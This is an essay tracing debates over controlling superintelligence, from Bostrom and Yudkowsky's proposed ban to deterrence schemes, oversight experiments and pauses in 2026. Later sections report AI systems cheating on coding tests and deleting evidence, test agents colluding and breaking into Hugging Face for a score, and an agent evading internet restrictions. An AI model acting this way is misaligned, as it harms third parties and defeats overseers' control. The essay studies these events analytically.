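Nick Bostrom returned to the old arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which reached far more readers than the mailing lists had. He pointed out that gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends more on what we do than on what they do. He thought our survival would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Vinge had made a similar point with rabbits. Bostrom added that humans have one advantage gorillas never had, because we get to build the stronger creature.

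Bostrom divided methods of control into two kinds. People can limit what a machine is able to do, by confining it, weakening it, rewarding obedience or setting tripwires that shut it down if they detect trouble. Or they can shape its motives, by giving it rules or modest goals, having it work out what people would want on reflection, or starting from a mind whose motives are already decent. Nearly everything on Turney's 1991 list fits one of these kinds. Bostrom thought limits could only work for a while, because people would eventually want to use the machine's full abilities, and somebody would have to get its motives right before then.

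In 2014 nobody had a machine they could use to test these ideas. Within ten years companies were selling programs that could hold a conversation and write software, and people could begin to measure what members of the mailing lists could only argue about.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind about force

In 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that coercing AI builders would only make matters worse, and wrote, "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope." In March 2023, after an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, he replied in TIME magazine that six months was far too little. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large processor clusters, track every processor sold, and cap the computing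 power anyone could use for training. The cap would fall as programmers found more efficient methods, which addresses a weakness in the fixed limit Hibbard proposed in 2003.

If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

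Yudkowsky had changed his mind about two things, one of which was whether the builders could succeed. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He still thought then that careful design could solve the problem, and Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that he turned from building a superhuman mind to making one safe. By 2022 he had lost hope in that. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, in which he announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity" and wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

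The way people now make AI was a major reason for this. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) explains that programmers write a fairly small piece of code, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the AI talks like a person. The numbers then produce many kinds of behaviour that nobody chose. Modern training is much closer to the simulated evolution that Leitl expected in 2000 than to the deliberate design Yudkowsky had planned, and it removes Yudkowsky's main reason for trusting the engineers.

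His view of governments also changed. He wrote in TIME that when friends told outsiders about the risk of extinction, the outsiders answered, "maybe we should not build AGI, then," which gave him "a tiny flash of hope". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By 2026, some people drafting a national ban on new data centres had asked his opinion, and he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from another country. They added a restriction on exporting the chips that data centres use. He now thinks politicians can be a lot more sensible than "angry libertarian literature" had led him to believe decades earlier.

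In 2000 he had also argued against force because of the danger of grey goo. No one has built self-copying nanomachines, so that danger is a much weaker reason today. He doesn't discuss grey goo in the 2026 essay.

### The argument for a ban

With Nate Soares, the president of his institute, Yudkowsky put the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title leaves out some conditions. As one reviewer spells out in *Book Review*, the claim is that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". The argument, as Yudkowsky gives it in the 2026 essay, runs roughly as follows:

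1. Developers can't choose or inspect what a modern AI ends up wanting.
2. Some methods that control a weaker AI will fail on a vastly stronger one, as engineering designs usually do when people scale them up.
3. A vastly stronger AI may hide its intentions until nobody can stop it, so people don't get a second attempt.
4. So the first failure kills everyone.

The second step is very plausible, and most of the dispute is about the third. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers get many attempts before the one that has to work. Yudkowsky points out that current systems often know when someone is testing them, and that some have cheated on a programming test and then removed the evidence. He takes this as a warning, but it also shows that people can still catch such systems and study why they cheat. How much that helps depends on whether lessons from weak deceivers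 hold for strong ones, which nobody knows yet.

The argument also assumes that a machine with goals nobody chose would pursue something that leaves no room for people, and would not care even slightly about leaving some. This seems likely for many goals but far from certain for all. The reviewer agrees with the book's thesis with "probably" before "dies", and the argument supports that version better.

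Other reviewers were harder on the book. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it more accessible than the pair's earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", with premises they never fully explain. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* called the argument urgent but "not well developed", and criticized the parables that open each chapter and the science-fiction story in the middle. The philosopher William MacAskill, answering a critic in the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, said it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development in the future", which is a much weaker position than calling for a stop now.

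People who share the worry also disagree about how to express it. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) describes one group that wants a moderate tone to keep its contacts in government and industry, and another, around Yudkowsky's institute, that thinks the public is tired of careful messages. He observes that each group believes what it says and also thinks its message is better publicity.

### Enforcing a ban

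The TIME article set off an argument about nuclear war. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the article's plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" at his own estimate of below 20%.

Suppose that enforcing the ban carries a chance *w* of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity, and that the ban lowers the chance of extinction by *r*. Counting only people now alive, the ban saves lives on average if:

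*r* > *w* / 2

If the risk of extinction is 20% and the ban would halve it, *r* is 10 percentage points, and the ban is better than no ban as long as *w* is below 20%. So a reader with moderate fears need not think the plan insane, unless war is quite likely. The likelihood of war depends on which country bombs which. The reader was imagining the United States attacking data centres in China, which could easily push *w* above 20%. Yudkowsky meant that both countries would already have joined a treaty and would enforce it against a third. His proposal is much less dangerous once both have joined, but getting them to join is the hard part.

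Another reader objected that bombing a country that never signed a treaty isn't enforcing the treaty. A defender replied that a country openly making biological weapons could expect retaliation whether or not it had signed the convention against them, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. But nobody bombed the Soviet laboratories that broke that convention. Someone offered a more useful precedent, recalling that Israel had destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But as another member pointed out, in both cases a nuclear power was attacking a country without nuclear weapons.

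In 2026, Yudkowsky considers the harder case, in which North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, builds an unmonitored data centre from stolen chips. He would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, because that would end badly for its rulers. He thinks it is very important to state such threats plainly, and suggests that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler read polite British warnings himself and missed the threat in them.

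A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* corrected the history, saying that Hitler did consult his foreign minister, who had convinced himself that the British were bluffing. If so, clearer wording might not have helped, because threats fail when the other side doesn't believe them. A threat to risk nuclear war over a data center is also hard to believe.

Yudkowsky writes that it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that the ban he wants "is not an invocation of force". He wants that force to come from a short list of authorities with known rules, so that people can foresee and avoid it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute, is the first draft of such rules. It proposes to halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. Yudkowsky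 summarises the idea as gathering the expensive chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

This is very like the system of chips and inspectors that Hibbard drafted for him in 2003, without the compulsory goal that Yudkowsky rejected.

Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons as proof that countries can slow the spread of a technology without a world tyranny. One commenter on the essay noted that the nuclear agreements followed Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and asked whether AI would need a catastrophe first. Another pointed out that AI has enormous commercial incentives behind it, which nuclear weapons never had. This is probably the more serious difference, although the AI industry depends on chips that only a few factories can make, and those factories are easier to monitor than thousands of programmers.

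### The attack on Altman's house

In 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PauseAI (2026), a group that campaigns for a treaty, said the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages there, and had no role in the organisation. Critics asked whether anyone who believed the warnings about extinction would be obliged to carry out similar attacks.

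Yudkowsky answers that private violence would not work. If one executive were gone, the company would appoint another. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death. This is a better reply to Leitl's plan to bomb individual laboratories than the one Yudkowsky gave in 2000, which relied mostly on morality and grey goo, because even the highest stakes can't justify harming people in an attack that prevents nothing.

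The argument goes a little too far. On his own premises, even a short delay gives people more time to agree on a treaty, so stopping one project might have some value. As he also says, the harm comes mainly from discrediting the people who want the treaty. Some of his allies were uneasy for another reason. One commenter was dissatisfied with long explanations of why terrorism would fail, when many people wanted to hear that it is evil.

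Others attacked Yudkowsky's distinction between force used by states and force used by anyone else. A commenter on his essay rightly pointed out that states can be unpredictable too, and added that the English Parliament fought Charles I in the name of rules that the king was breaking. *You can't trust violence* (2026) defends the distinction, arguing that it is hard to imagine a more legitimate use of force than a government saving everyone alive. The distinction also has a practical basis in the case of a ban on superintelligence, because only states could enforce one everywhere.

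Yudkowsky also complained that opponents had invented a quotation in which he proposed "nuking datacenters". A commenter pointed to an earlier remark in which Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty committing the United States and China to use nuclear weapons. Someone else then quoted his retraction, in which he apologised for the example and said he had been thinking aloud about what a surviving world might look like, at a time when he had no hope for any such policy.

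### States that threaten one another's projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, do not expect a treaty of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and could not verify that their rivals had stopped. They instead propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI. The rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack data centres with missiles.

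Yudkowsky had objected to Leitl that everyone else could claim the same right to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on this for deterrence, since a state has little reason to start a project that it expects its rivals to strike.

They also need fewer assumptions than Leitl, who had to believe that a runaway machine would probably kill people. A government has just as much reason to stop a rival's superintelligence if it is certain the machine would obey orders, because the government would then be at the rival's mercy. If the machine disobeyed, everyone would be in danger.

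It is unclear whether the threat would work. It is compared to nuclear deterrence, which depends on attacks being obvious, but training runs look much alike from outside. Governments would have to agree roughly where ordinary competition ends and a bid for dominance begins. They would also need time to act, and if AI's rise from human level took a week, spies might learn of it only afterward. In a slower rise, countries could repeatedly delay a rival through sabotage, but they would spend years guessing at each other's intentions, and one that wrongly suspected a breakthrough might attack a harmless laboratory. In that case, a cyberattack would at least kill fewer people than a bombing.

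Some critics object to treating AI as a weapon at all. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a response to a proposal by the company that makes Claude, argues that the company's warnings reinforce the American habit of seeing AI as a weapon against China. The Project points out that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s, and fears that national security claims will again favour the state over individuals and inventors. This precedent is a good reason to keep national security powers over AI narrow, but it is less helpful for judging whether AI is dangerous, because encryption mostly protected its users.

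### Mothers, slaves and trading partners

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work behind modern AI, has often said that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. In August 2025 he told a conference in Las Vegas that he could think of only one good example, a baby controlling its mother. He doubted that people could stay dominant over machines much smarter than they are, and proposed giving the machines something like maternal instincts so that they would still care about people after surpassing them. He admitted that he didn't know how engineers would do this.

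Molloy had suggested much the same in September 2000, and both versions have the merit of explaining where the machine's kindness would come from. Hinton is proposing coexistence rather than control, since a baby can't decide what its mother does or stop her against her will, and influences her only because she cares. His proposal depends entirely on the builders' success in shaping the machine's goals.

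Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, disagreed and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is about the kind of life people would have. Mothers constantly overrule babies for good reasons, but babies grow up, and humans living beside a superintelligence might not. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered the idea a simplified version of his own, in which engineers give AI two fixed guardrails, submission to humans and empathy. Submission and empathy can conflict when people give orders that will hurt themselves, as happens in Williamson's story.

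Elon Musk has offered another reason for hope. According to Yudkowsky, Musk plans to build a superintelligence that values truth and would keep people alive because they generate truths. Such a machine might well find people interesting, but it would also have reason to get truths with as few resources as possible, and people use a lot of land and energy that it could devote to telescopes.

Trade came up again in January 2026, when More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online. The announcement of the event, *AI and Human Change*, presented Yudkowsky as calling for a global halt and More as favouring progress "guided by informed risk-taking". Mindplex's reviewer, a self-declared transhumanist, reports an argument that peace with AIs should rest on trade and mutual concessions, because AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves. This is good advice for dealing with machines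 of roughly human strength, but the stronger a machine became, the less it would have to gain from the bargain, as Leitl told Molloy.

Vita-More remarked that the four had known one another for decades and were all good people, but that "we're not aligned." The reviewer concludes that people should get used to misalignment. But the four friends have similar needs and powers, and none of them could take everything the others own, so their disagreements are a poor guide to disagreement with something that could win every dispute.

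The others answered Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. Airlines and hospitals rely on this model, which works when the holes are in different places by chance. It protects less well against a clever machine searching for a way through all the layers, although each extra layer still makes this harder. The others also wanted a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. Moravec had made a similar reply to Joy in 2000.

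More mainly argued against delay, because people are dying of old age now and AGI could help save them. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that making a superhuman mind safe could reasonably take thirty years or more. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so about 1.8 billion would die over thirty years, equal to some 22% of everyone now alive. If AGI would have prevented all of those deaths from the first day, which is a generous assumption, a thirty-year ban would save lives on average only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 22 percentage points. Yudkowsky thinks it would lower the risk by far more. Someone who puts the whole risk at 10% should side with More, at least if they count only people now alive. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a ban for a much smaller reduction in risk, because a delay would do those generations little harm, while extinction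 would prevent them from existing.

Yudkowsky still supported his treaty, and said he would call it a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. The reviewer, who had responded to the book in Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), was not persuaded by Yudkowsky's complaint that modern AIs are black boxes. He wrote that people are black boxes too, and sometimes surprise us horribly. That's true, but nobody would give a person unlimited power for that reason.

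### Weaker overseers and stronger machines

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark tried to estimate how well a ladder of monitors, the possible way out of Turney's regress, would work. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to deceive or outwit an overseer: the party game Mafia, a debate, a search for a flaw hidden in a computer program, and a war game. They measured strength with Elo ratings, as chess players do. A gap of 400 points means the stronger side should win about ten times for each loss.

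They then calculated the number of steps in the ladder that gave the overseers the best chance of success in each game. Against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer, that chance was 51.7% in the debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the search for hidden flaws and 9.4% in the war game. The chances fell as the gap grew.

These numbers weaken the case for relying on a ladder alone. But overseers in a real laboratory could also search a machine's records, question several copies separately, or refuse to run it, so the numbers are not forecasts of what would happen there. Overseers did about five times as well in the debate as in the war game, so people may be able to arrange the work to make checking easier, though a superintelligence would be far more than 400 points ahead.

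The ladder also works only if the machines don't collude. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

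Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts of it, OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. As Turney had feared, the people in charge didn't notice disobedience in time to stop it. The agents broke into other people's computers in pursuit of a test score, which didn't require them to hate anyone or want freedom.

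Unlike a superintelligence in Atkins's locked room, the agents had connections to exploit, and people contained them once they knew. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, partly because people had misconfigured the tests. The systems of 2026 are also well short of the superintelligence that the lists imagined. They beat experts at some tasks, including persuasion in a text chat, but in September over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security. The incidents are evidence about weaker machines that people confined carelessly, and they give little reason to expect better results with stronger ones.

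### Pauses in 2026

Vinge and Moravec argued that competition would defeat any attempt to hold back. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In September the company stopped most work with its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and shelved a planned release. Companies will evidently give up some advantage when their own systems alarm them.

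Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a broader request that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Google announced its next frontier model within days of OpenAI's pause.
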